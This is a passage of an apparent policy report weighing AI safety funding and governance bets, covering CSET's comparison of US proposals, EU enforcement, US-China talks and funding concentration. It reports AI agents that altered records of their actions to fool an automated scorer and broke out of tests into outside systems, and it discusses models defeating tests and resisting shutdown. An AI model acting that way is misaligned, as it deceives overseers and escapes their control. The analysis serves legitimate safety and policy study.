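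People who prepare plans for after an incident accept much of this but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Governments seldom restrict an industry because of a harm that has not yet happened, so an incident can make new measures politically possible. Work done beforehand may determine whether the response turns out well or badly. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend emergency plans that are broad and easy to put into effect. However, people with a plan ready may exaggerate an ambiguous event in order to use it.

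MIRI also wants governments to prepare, though it says that waiting for a disaster before acting is reckless. Its example of how preparation matters is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks as an occasion to do so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. A shock can therefore bring about whatever policy has determined supporters at the time, whether or not it fits the problem. Klonick has the same worry about kill switches. For a safety portfolio, this is a reason to fund detailed plans early, including plans for more powerful systems than the one likely to cause the incident.

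### What limited incidents can reveal

Tracing the attack to OpenAI's agents was the step that worked best. People noticed the attack only after it had happened, largely thanks to the victim, and observers never agreed on what it meant. The companies acted briefly, after the harm was done. Earlier warnings from OpenAI's own staff and monitoring tools had not been enough to stop a test.

Even this mixed result came from a fairly easy case. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They tried to alter records of their actions, but mainly to fool the automated scorer. People are less likely to discover incidents in which agents hide their actions from them. Suppose agents do this in half of all incidents, and people notice 90% of the open incidents and 10% of the hidden ones. Nine out of ten known incidents would then be open ones, and agents would look far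 less deceptive than they were. For this reason, Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

The most serious danger may not have a smaller version. As writers at MIRI put it, an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. If the danger depends on whether a system can prevent people from shutting it down, every incident before a system can do that will end with people shutting it down. A series of contained incidents is therefore to be expected whether or not later systems will remain controllable. People can learn a great deal from such incidents about a company's monitoring and what its training rewards, but very little about whether later systems will remain controllable.

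## Five governance proposals that need a capable state

Even when everyone understands an incident, regulation follows only if a government is able and willing to write and enforce the rules. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) looked for requirements like these in five American proposals for governing AI. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, their study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they call these requirements assumptions and warn that a false one shared by several proposals could undermine entire governance frameworks.

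### How CSET compared the proposals

CSET chose proposals from different parts of society.

| Proposal | Source | First published | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk | A company | October 2023 | OpenAI tests its models, tracks catastrophic risks and decides whether to deploy |
| Zero Trust AI Governance | Three civil society groups | August 2023 | Agencies enforce existing consumer, discrimination and competition law, and companies must prove that they comply |
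| Frontier AI Regulation | 24 scholars | July 2023 | Safety standards, disclosures to regulators and licences for the riskiest models |
| SB-1047 | A California state senator | February 2024 | Safety protocols, outside audits, a way to shut models down, and liability for harm |
| Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks | Four US senators | April 2024 | A federal body licenses models after tests of whether they could help with weapons of mass destruction |

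None of the five is a law in this form. SB-1047 came closest, but California's governor vetoed it in September 2024.

Narayanan and colleagues asked four questions about each proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They also examined how the answers depend on one another. SB-1047, for example, has outside auditors check whether developers comply, which assumes that auditors with enough skill and access exist. CSET counted an assumption as shared if at least two of the five proposals contained it.

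### Different tools, the same institutions

| Assumption | Proposals that contain it |
|---|---|
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | 5 |
| Disclosures from companies about AI development are useful | 5 |
| Safety and risk management standards are necessary | 5 |
| Government has the talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 |
| Outside auditors exist and have the capacity and access to do their work | 4 |
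| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Identifying and tracking risks before they become harms is effective | 4 |
| Frameworks for reporting incidents are necessary | 3 |
| Preventing the leak or theft of models is effective | 3 |

The proposals differ much more in their tools than in the institutions they need. The scholars want licences for the riskiest models, whereas SB-1047 would have required computing providers to keep records of their customers. Only SB-1047 assumes that developers can shut a model down completely. A legislature could therefore choose among different methods, but four of the five proposals would be hard to carry out if the government lacked technical staff, and four if there were too few competent auditors.

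Four of the five proposals assume that people can identify risks before they become harms, which is close to the assumption of a legible warning. The exception, Zero Trust AI Governance, concentrates on harms such as violations of consumer and civil rights. An agency can enforce existing law against those harms without foreseeing a catastrophe. But the proposal relies heavily on government, so it still depends on another of the shared assumptions.

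OpenAI's proposal is the only one that leaves most oversight to industry, which makes it a partial hedge against weak governments. But it depends on the company's continued commitment, and OpenAI has since disbanded the team that the proposal assigned to align superintelligent systems.

CSET's counts have several limits. Narayanan and colleagues don't claim that the five proposals represent their sectors. Nearly all the people behind the proposals are based in the United States. The proposals date from 2023 and 2024, though CSET expects newer ones to rely on some of the same assumptions. If a proposal doesn't mention a condition, CSET leaves the cell blank rather than treating the omission as disagreement. A proposal may need a condition that its authors never thought to mention, so the counts could understate how much the proposals have in common.

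Two other limits matter more for judging a portfolio. CSET doesn't estimate how likely any assumption is to be true, so the bet behind a count of four may be safe or reckless. It also leaves out when to govern, because the proposals rarely discuss the order of their measures. The analysis therefore can't show how many of them need AI to progress slowly enough for a legislature to keep up, though all four that rely on government probably do.

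CSET also notes that several policies may overburden the same auditors or experts, a problem that counting assumptions would miss. Suppose there are enough auditors for 30 audits a year, and two laws each require 20. The assumption that enough auditors are available holds for either law alone but not for both, so adding the second law could make the first less reliable.

### Making an assumption true instead of hedging against it

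CSET recommends that policymakers invest in the conditions that many proposals share. All five proposals need some way to share information, so a government that pays to develop reporting channels makes each one easier to carry out and can decide later which to adopt. This is a good argument for some concentration. A condition that four proposals need is a serious weakness if it does not hold, but improving it helps all four.

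A hedge leaves the assumption as doubtful as before and adds a bet that doesn't need it. A short calculation shows when each is better. Let a be the probability that the assumption holds, and Q the probability that all the existing bets fail if it doesn't. If the bets seldom all fail when the assumption holds, then

P(all fail) ≈ (1 − a) × Q

Suppose an investment removes a share s of the doubt about the assumption, reducing it from 1 − a to (1 − s) × (1 − a). This multiplies the risk by 1 − s. A hedge that fails with probability h, whether or not the assumption holds, multiplies the risk by h. Investing is therefore better when s is greater than 1 − h, the hedge's chance of success.

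The table applies this to the four invented bets from the start of the report. Each bet fails 30% of the time if the assumption holds and 95% of the time if it doesn't. The investment makes the assumption ten percentage points more likely to hold, and the hedge succeeds 40% of the time.

| Chance that the assumption holds (invented figures) | All bets fail, with no change | After investing | After adding the hedge |
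|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 39.2% |
| 50% | 41.1% | 33.1% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 16.9% | 8.9% | 10.2% |

The investment lowers the risk by about eight points in every row. It beats the hedge in the last row because a ten-point gain in the assumption's probability removes half of the remaining doubt there, compared with only an eighth in the first row. Investing is therefore most attractive when an assumption is nearly true already, and hedging when it is probably false. If the assumption starts with an 80% chance of being true, doing both would reduce the risk to 5.3%.

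These figures assume that one successful bet is enough, but much of governance is a chain in which every link must hold. A company has to notice an incident and report it, an official has to understand the report, and an agency has to act. With four such links, raising the chance that the assumption holds from 80% to 90% increases the chance that every link holds only from 19.2% to 21.6%, because each link can still fail for separate reasons. Adding a route that doesn't depend on the chain would help far more.

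The choice also depends on whether money can make the assumption more likely to hold. Governments and private funders can train auditors and design reporting forms, but whether people can identify a risk before it causes harm depends partly on how AI systems behave. Better tests would help, but a model that recognises tests could still defeat them, so there is a stronger case for hedging against this assumption. Some assumptions may also become true without government action. SB-1047 would have required a way to shut models down, and OpenAI has since built its own system for quickly stopping a research model's output, though this is much less than a proven way to shut down every copy of a model.

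CSET addresses its advice to policymakers, which is a problem when the doubtful assumption is about policymakers themselves. A government that doesn't want to regulate AI is unlikely to pay for the staff who would do it. Private funders can help by training people, but only a government can give them the authority to regulate.

### Europe's new powers

The European Union already has many of the powers that the proposals would give American authorities. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

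According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the office had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market. The law requires both for very capable models. The companies had replied, and the office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had taken place in Europe.

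Virkkunen said that companies must report such incidents and had done so, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a problem for the assumption that all five American proposals share, because even a government that has the legal power to demand information and is willing to use it can obtain only what the company has noticed. Investing in channels between companies and regulators won't solve this unless companies also monitor their own systems better.

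The law's scope is also uncertain. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that it covers the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that, although the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. Even on this broader reading, the rules would apply to an internal test only after its containment had failed, which is late for a plan that relies on finding risks before they do harm.

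By October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. Punto Informatico calls the October requests an investigation, but a month later Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. The office acted within three weeks of gaining its powers, and regulators normally gather facts before they punish anyone, so it would be unfair to conclude that the law has failed. But while the office has shown that it can ask questions, it has not yet shown whether it can judge the answers or restrict a model that a large company wants to sell.

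### American rules that are late or voluntary

In the United States, some important duties have yet to begin. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits only from 2028. Illinois has a good reason to wait, since CSET cites research that found AI auditors were not independent enough and the standards for their work were poorly defined. But METR found that the length of task models can complete has doubled about every 131 days on average since 2023. If that pace continues, it will double about three times between December 2026 and the start of 2028, and auditors may by then be ready only for the models of 2026.

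The federal government has relied more on voluntary action. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it, so it depends more on the companies' will than on the state's. The accord can take effect sooner than a law, which is an advantage if AI is progressing quickly, but a company under competitive pressure could abandon it just as quickly.

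The accord, the Illinois law and the EU's testing rules all need competent outsiders to examine AI companies. The three come from different governments and have different legal force, but a shortage of qualified examiners would weaken them all. In 2026, models from three competing companies broke into outside systems during tests run by the same start-up, which showed the danger of relying on a few specialists.

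On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. This resembles the proposal in Zero Trust AI Governance to start by enforcing existing laws. An agency can do that without waiting for a legislature, but it has to fit new problems into old legal categories, and an open investigation doesn't by itself limit what companies may build.

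### What an agreement with China would need

An international agreement needs at least two functioning states. Even a simple promise to warn each other about incidents depends on companies noticing an incident and telling their own government, which must recognise it as serious and be willing to admit it to a rival. The rival then needs someone to receive the warning, believe it and respond. An agreement to limit AI development would also require each government to control its own developers, check on the other's, and trust that keeping its promise would not give the other a decisive lead.

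If two governments each had a 60% chance of meeting their side of an agreement, independently of each other, both would do so 36% of the time. If each did so exactly when the other did, both would do so 60% of the time. Correlation helps here, as it does whenever every part of a plan must succeed. Diplomacy can create this correlation by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of regular talks on economics and trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for warnings about major AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said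 the next exchange would take place by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) pointed out that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, either government could avoid reporting an embarrassing incident by deciding it was too minor.

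UDN reports that the two governments set the next dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Three days before that date, the commentator Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the talks from reporting harm towards preventing it, but it would require each government to impose duties on its own companies.

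Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding may still be useful, because both leaders can be asked to honour a principle they have accepted. But it covers military decisions and wouldn't have prevented any of the incidents of 2026.

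The evidence of the two governments' political will is mixed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a report that Trump said both leaders want regulations, but VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government can want both a lead and an agreement, but China has less reason to accept limits on development if it expects them to preserve a US lead.

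The dialogue is also vulnerable to trade disputes. China's commerce ministry says that follow-up work will continue under the trade talks, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. Linking the two has helped so far, since officials who already meet about tariffs can add AI to the agenda. But a trade dispute could interrupt both the regular dialogue and the incident channel, perhaps when the two governments most need to avoid a misunderstanding.

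### Lack of capacity, will or time

A government may fail to act because it can't, because it doesn't want to, or because it starts too late. These failures can look the same from outside but call for different remedies.

| What is missing | Example from 2026 | What could help | What would help little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The European Commission lacks an overall picture of AI incidents | Technical staff, auditors, standard reports and clear legal powers | A stricter law that the same staff must enforce |
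| Will | Trump opposes international regulation of AI | Public pressure, or a credible offer from a rival to accept the same limits | More experts for an agency whose leaders won't use them |
| Time | Audits in Illinois begin in 2028 | Giving agencies powers in advance, or slowing AI development | A better law that takes longer to pass |

Asking what would change if one obstacle disappeared can help tell these obstacles apart. With twice as many specialists, the EU's AI Office would probably understand the companies' replies sooner, so capacity is at least part of its problem. The White House's accord with the companies would still be voluntary even if the White House doubled its own specialists.

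The three are also connected. Narayanan and colleagues note that governments need political will to attract technical staff and to stand up to companies that lobby against regulation, so a lack of will today leads to a lack of capacity later. Winter and Bullock propose building capacity early and regulating later if necessary, which deals well with a shortage of time. But governments would need enough will at the start to spend money on a danger that many voters can't yet see, and enough at the end to use the powers.

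More warnings may not create that political will. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of people losing control of AI. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers would need before they acted. She wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her question suggests that, at least in Washington, a lack of warnings is no longer the obstacle.

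A funder who mistakes a lack of will for a lack of capacity may train experts whom no government consults. A funder who makes the opposite mistake may campaign for a law before anyone can carry it out. Companies could then pass a weak audit and claim their systems were safe, and the public might be less likely to demand anything better.

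## What the field as a whole is betting on, and what would hedge it

The damage from a shared assumption depends partly on how many independent funders there are and what they pay for. A single funder who misjudges why a government fails to act wastes only their own money, but if most AI safety funding comes from people who share the misjudgement, the whole field makes the same mistake.

### Where the money comes from

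Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much 13 philanthropic funders give to AI safety. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, is one of the 13. It last updated the figures on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
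| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

These figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the first total and 54% of the second. Economists often measure concentration by taking each funder's share of the total, s, and calculating

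N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. It is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so the 13 funders are about as concentrated as three equal ones.

Even three may be too many, because the same donors supply several of the funders. Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn is paying for the rest. Both men also helped fund the first round of Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it also directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, though this covers all its causes. Astralis says it pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts no money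 from major AI companies.

The totals are rough. Some grants appear twice, because one funder gives to another. The 2026 column mixes money already granted with money that funders hope to grant. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that Longview has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Manifund leaves out many other donors, what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and most government spending. It also leaves out NVIDIA's commitment to give British researchers computing power that the company values at $250 million over five years.

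Manifund doesn't divide the money by type of work. The nearest substitute comes from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. This category doesn't mention AI policy, which Coefficient Giving also funds, so these figures don't show how the money divides between technical work and governance. The largest AI grants named in the post all support research or measurement: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

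Few people decide where this money goes. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the organisation approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if AI is advancing quickly, but it leaves fewer people to question an assumption. SFF involves more people in its decisions. Its 2026 round had twelve part-time recommenders, and about 40 other people each control a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for faster grants.

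A single large funder can still hold a diverse portfolio if it sets out to. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, and says its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. That reduces the risk of being wrong about when powerful AI arrives, but doesn't by itself cover the risk that warnings will be unclear or that governments won't act.

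### What people work on

Headcounts give a better breakdown by type. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. Adding up the entries for active organisations gives this division:

| Type of work | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
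| Varied technical research | 190 | 17% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 11% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 9% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 8% |
| Other technical work | 110 | 10% |
| Governance | 223 | 20% |
| Non-technical research | 161 | 15% |
| Advocacy | 79 | 7% |
| Forecasting, whistleblower support and watchdogs | 26 | 2% |

Non-technical work rose from a quarter of the field to almost half in three years. Much of it aims to change what governments do, so the field probably now depends more on functioning states.

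The categories are crude because each entry puts an organisation's whole technical or non-technical staff under one heading. All 40 of Anthropic's technical FTEs count as interpretability, although the company also has teams for evaluations and for controlling untrusted models. International coordination has no category of its own. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the list actually counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and misses many academics and Chinese groups. He added that his own centre has about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. A commenter from another centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks.

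Estimates of how many people work on technical AI safety depend heavily on whom they include. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on "iterative alignment" alone, mostly in the teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training. That is almost as many people as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts in all technical safety work, because it lists only 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind.

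Arb Research also lists the assumptions behind each line of work. For iterative alignment, these include that "things are generally smooth", that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and perhaps that people can read the models' thoughts. The largest technical effort therefore relies on both continuity and legible warnings. The projects that Arb Research marks as designed for the worst case are much smaller. It estimates 5 to 50 FTEs for AI control, which tries to get useful work from models that may be hostile, and 1 to 10 for each of several theoretical projects.

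These estimates are also rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". According to its *Methodology* page, the review excludes policy, misuse and resilience, and collects no public funding figures. Paper counts also hint at where effort goes within evaluations. The website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 34 papers on evaluating capabilities in general and 13 on autonomy, but only 6 on weapons of mass destruction.

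### Four kinds of work, three assumptions

The classification in this table is this report's own. "Needs" means the work would mostly fail without the condition, and "helped by" means it would lose some of its value. The table marks whether continuity is relative to inputs or to calendar time.

| | Continuity | Legible warning | Functioning state | Redundant or chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | **Needs** (inputs): a test designed around today's models must still be able to measure the next one. | **Needs**: a dangerous model must reveal itself in the test, and people must understand the result. | **Helped by**: a company can act on its own results, but only a state can compel one that refuses. | Chained: they supply the evidence on which others act. |
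| Interpretability | **Helped by** (inputs): tools transfer more easily between similar models, but researchers can fit them again to a new one. | **Helped by**: it can expose danger that behaviour hides, but someone must still believe the reading. | **Does not need**: a developer can study and adjust its own models without a law. | Redundant when it makes a model safer directly, chained when it checks a test. |
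| Governance | **Needs** (calendar time): governments take months or years to write rules and begin enforcing them. | **Needs**: most rules tighten only when someone identifies a danger. | **Needs**: someone must enforce the rules against companies that would gain by breaking them. | Chained: it acts on evidence from evaluations. |
| International coordination | **Needs** (calendar time): governments must agree on limits and ways to check them before the systems exist. | **Helped by**: rivals could agree in advance, but a danger they both recognise gives them a reason to. | **Needs**: each government must control its own developers and keep its promises. | Chained: it depends on rules within each country. |

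Seven of the 12 cells are marked "needs" and only one is marked "does not need". Every kind of work relies on continuity to some extent, but not always in the same sense. If AI research accelerated while each model remained only a modest step beyond the last, governance and coordination would fall behind, but evaluations and interpretability might keep up. A sudden leap from one model to the next would threaten all four.

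Some cells are debatable. The governance row describes the typical proposal, but enforcing existing consumer law doesn't require anyone to foresee a catastrophe, and a company can follow its own safety rules without a government. The interpretability row may be too generous. The same review describes a practical branch of the field that uses simple tools such as probes and judges them by results on substitute tasks, so this branch depends on those results carrying over to real dangers. Another group, with an estimated 1 to 10 FTEs, assumes that probes and steering will not transfer if later AI runs on a different kind of computation. If that is right, interpretability needs continuity too.

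Evaluations and governance employ about 30% of the people in the 2025 count, but for many purposes they work only together, so funding both does not protect against the failure of either. Interpretability is the only one of the four that could make a model safer without depending on a later step. It could therefore serve as a hedge inside the existing portfolio, but in experiments so far it has been too unreliable for that role.

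### Four candidate hedges

Each of the following proposals drops an assumption that much of the portfolio needs, and adds another.

| Proposal | What it drops | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Developers will notice when a system has dangerous goals | A very capable system can have no goals, and developers will choose to use it |
| Resilience | Warnings will come before serious harm | The harm will be limited and slow enough for people to respond |
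| Early halt | Progress will be gradual and a clearer warning will come in time | Governments will act on the evidence they have now, and can detect cheating |
| Deterrence | Rival states will trust one another enough to agree on limits | They can detect and sabotage one another's projects without starting a war |

Scientist AI was the technique in Dung and Mai's comparison that avoided most failure modes by design. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed combining a model of the world that generates theories to explain data with a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts are meant to express uncertainty. If such a system had no goals of its own, it would have no reason to cheat on tests, even if it could recognise every one, and developers would not have to catch it hiding its goals.

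The proposal relies instead on the claim that a system can become extremely good at explaining the world without starting to pursue ends in it. It also assumes there is a market for such a system, although customers pay for agents that complete tasks. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail for an agent would make it easier to sell, but would reintroduce an agent. A developer could adopt the design without government involvement, but that would not stop a competitor from building something more dangerous. LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop the idea, had about 10 FTEs in the 2025 count, less than 1% of the total.

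Resilience measures instead address harm that has already begun. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. He doubts that even 99% reliability would be enough. In a hypothetical case where 50 dangers each had an independent 1% chance of getting past prevention, there would be a 39% chance that at least one got through.

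Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan with its trigger, the actions they would take and the resources they have set aside. The registry would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts. Participants might also post bonds, which they would lose if they did not act when their own trigger occurred. He bases the case for filing in advance on experiments on climate cooperation. When people don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they stop contributing to the effort to avoid it, even if they would all prefer to cooperate, partly because each expects the others to hold back.

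A registry of this kind can work without a warning before the first harm, but it still requires a competent public authority. It also helps only in disasters that leave people the time and means to respond, which excludes the sudden loss of control that worries many safety researchers most. Some resilience work depends less on AI policy. Better outbreak detection and protective equipment help against an engineered pathogen even if no one learns that AI helped design it. Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation also lists biological and cyber resilience among its priorities, so this hedge may be less neglected than the policies Mengesha studied suggest.

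Supporters of an early halt would stop frontier development before anyone has decisive evidence of danger. Their proposals range from Lifland's pause to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and none depends on a future incident to settle the argument. A halt that came early enough would also protect against a sudden jump, because nobody would train the model that made it.

In exchange, an early halt requires more of governments than almost any other bet in the portfolio. They would have to impose large costs on a successful industry because of a danger that many people doubt, and then detect anyone who continued in secret. Manifund reports that Tallinn's priorities include some of the necessary tools, such as data-centre certification, speed limits, off-switches and controls built into chips. PauseAI, ControlAI and the advocacy arm of MIRI, which all campaign for some form of halt or ban,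 had 35 FTEs between them in the 2025 count, about 3% of the field.

A temporary halt could also make continuity a less safe assumption for everyone else. If the computing power available for training kept growing about fourfold a year during a two-year halt, companies could train their next model with about 16 times as much as they used for their last. A temporary halt would therefore also have to restrict the growth of computing power, or limit how quickly companies could resume.

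Deterrence requires a different kind of action from governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state that tries to gain dominance through AI loses control of the system, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Each state knows this, so none dares to make the attempt.

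This argument avoids two difficulties that other bets face. Rivals don't need to trust one another, and they don't need to know whether the system is aligned, because they would object to the system either way. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already approaching this situation, and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change the competition between states.

However, the added assumptions are demanding. A state must detect a dangerous project in time, although little of what happens in a data centre is visible from outside. It must also know which step would provoke an attack, and be able to disable the project without setting off a wider war. If AI research accelerated sharply, a state could have only weeks between noticing a project and being unable to stop it, so deterrence also assumes that progress is continuous in calendar time. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend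 clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more transparency about what happens inside them. They also class setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects as "wicked" problems, whose solutions tend to create new difficulties. A threshold for sabotage would be much harder to agree on than the threshold for incident warnings, which the United States and China have yet to publish.

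Three of the four proposals need governments to act, but in different ways. Deterrence could work where domestic regulation fails, because a government that refuses to regulate its own companies may still be eager to spy on a rival's. But a government without technical staff would probably do badly at both. For a funder mainly worried that states will not function, the best candidates are therefore Scientist AI and the kinds of resilience that hospitals, companies and charities can build on their own.

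The proposals also affect one another. Threats of sabotage could destroy the goodwill needed to negotiate a halt, or they could give both sides a reason to prefer a halt. Transparency about data centres would support either strategy, because a state needs much the same information to check an agreement as to enforce a threat. A funder can therefore invest in transparency without deciding in advance which strategy will work.

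### The argument for concentrating

If safety work can achieve little in the worlds where an assumption is false, money and effort should go to the worlds where they can change the outcome, rather than being spread evenly over every possible world. On this view, Google DeepMind is right to prepare for gradual progress, since nobody knows how to make a system safe if its abilities leap far beyond anything researchers have studied.

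The argument can be made exact. Let a be the probability that the assumption holds. Suppose the next grant would raise the chance of a good outcome by m if it went to mainstream work and the assumption held, and by h if it went to a hedge and the assumption was false. Suppose too that each kind of work is useless in the other's world. The mainstream grant is then worth a × m and the hedge (1 − a) × h, so the hedge is better when

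h / m > a / (1 − a)

A funder who is fairly confident in the assumption needs a strong reason to hedge. At a = 80%, the hedge must do more than four times as much good if the assumption is false as mainstream work does if it is true. At a = 95%, it must do more than 19 times as much.

Neglect can be that reason, because the first projects in an area are usually the most valuable. Suppose each doubling of mainstream spending adds four percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if the assumption holds, and the assumption has an 80% chance of holding. The table compares two uses of another $50 million.

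| Current spending (invented figures) | Gain from doubling the hedge, if the assumption is false | $50 million more for mainstream work | $50 million more for the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $950 million mainstream, $50 million hedge | 4 points | 0.24 points | 0.80 points |
| $950 million mainstream, $50 million hedge | 1 point | 0.24 points | 0.20 points |
| $950 million mainstream, $50 million hedge | 0.2 points | 0.24 points | 0.04 points |
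| $500 million for each | 4 points | 0.44 points | 0.11 points |

Funding the neglected hedge is much better in the first row, because $50 million doubles the hedge's funding but adds only about 5% to mainstream work. Concentration is slightly better in the second row and clearly better in the third, where the hedge is close to hopeless. It is also better in the last row, where the hedge works as well as in the first but is no longer neglected. Under these assumptions about returns, the best split of $1 billion gives the hedge $200 million if doubling its funding adds four points, about $59 million if it adds one, and about $12 million if it adds 0.2.

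Mengesha defends resilience in the same way. He accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk and asks only where additional effort would do the most good. Someone can believe most money should go to mainstream work and still think the next grant should go elsewhere.

The calculation may overstate the value of small hedges, because some bets achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Half the votes needed to ban superintelligence would not produce a ban, and a deterrent does not work if the rival doesn't believe in it. If a hedge needed $500 million to have any effect, $50 million would be wasted unless other funders contributed the rest. This is a reason to choose one or two hedges and fund them adequately, though doing so also concentrates the portfolio.

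### When the estimate of what is hopeless is wrong

The case for concentrating depends on how likely the assumption is to hold and how little anyone could do if it didn't. People often base both judgements on the same picture of how AI works. Shah and colleagues, for example, find sudden jumps unlikely partly because nobody has described a convincing way for one to happen. Without such a description, it is also hard to say how anyone would prepare. If researchers have overlooked a mechanism that could cause jumps, then jumps are more likely than they seem, and people may be able to do more about them.

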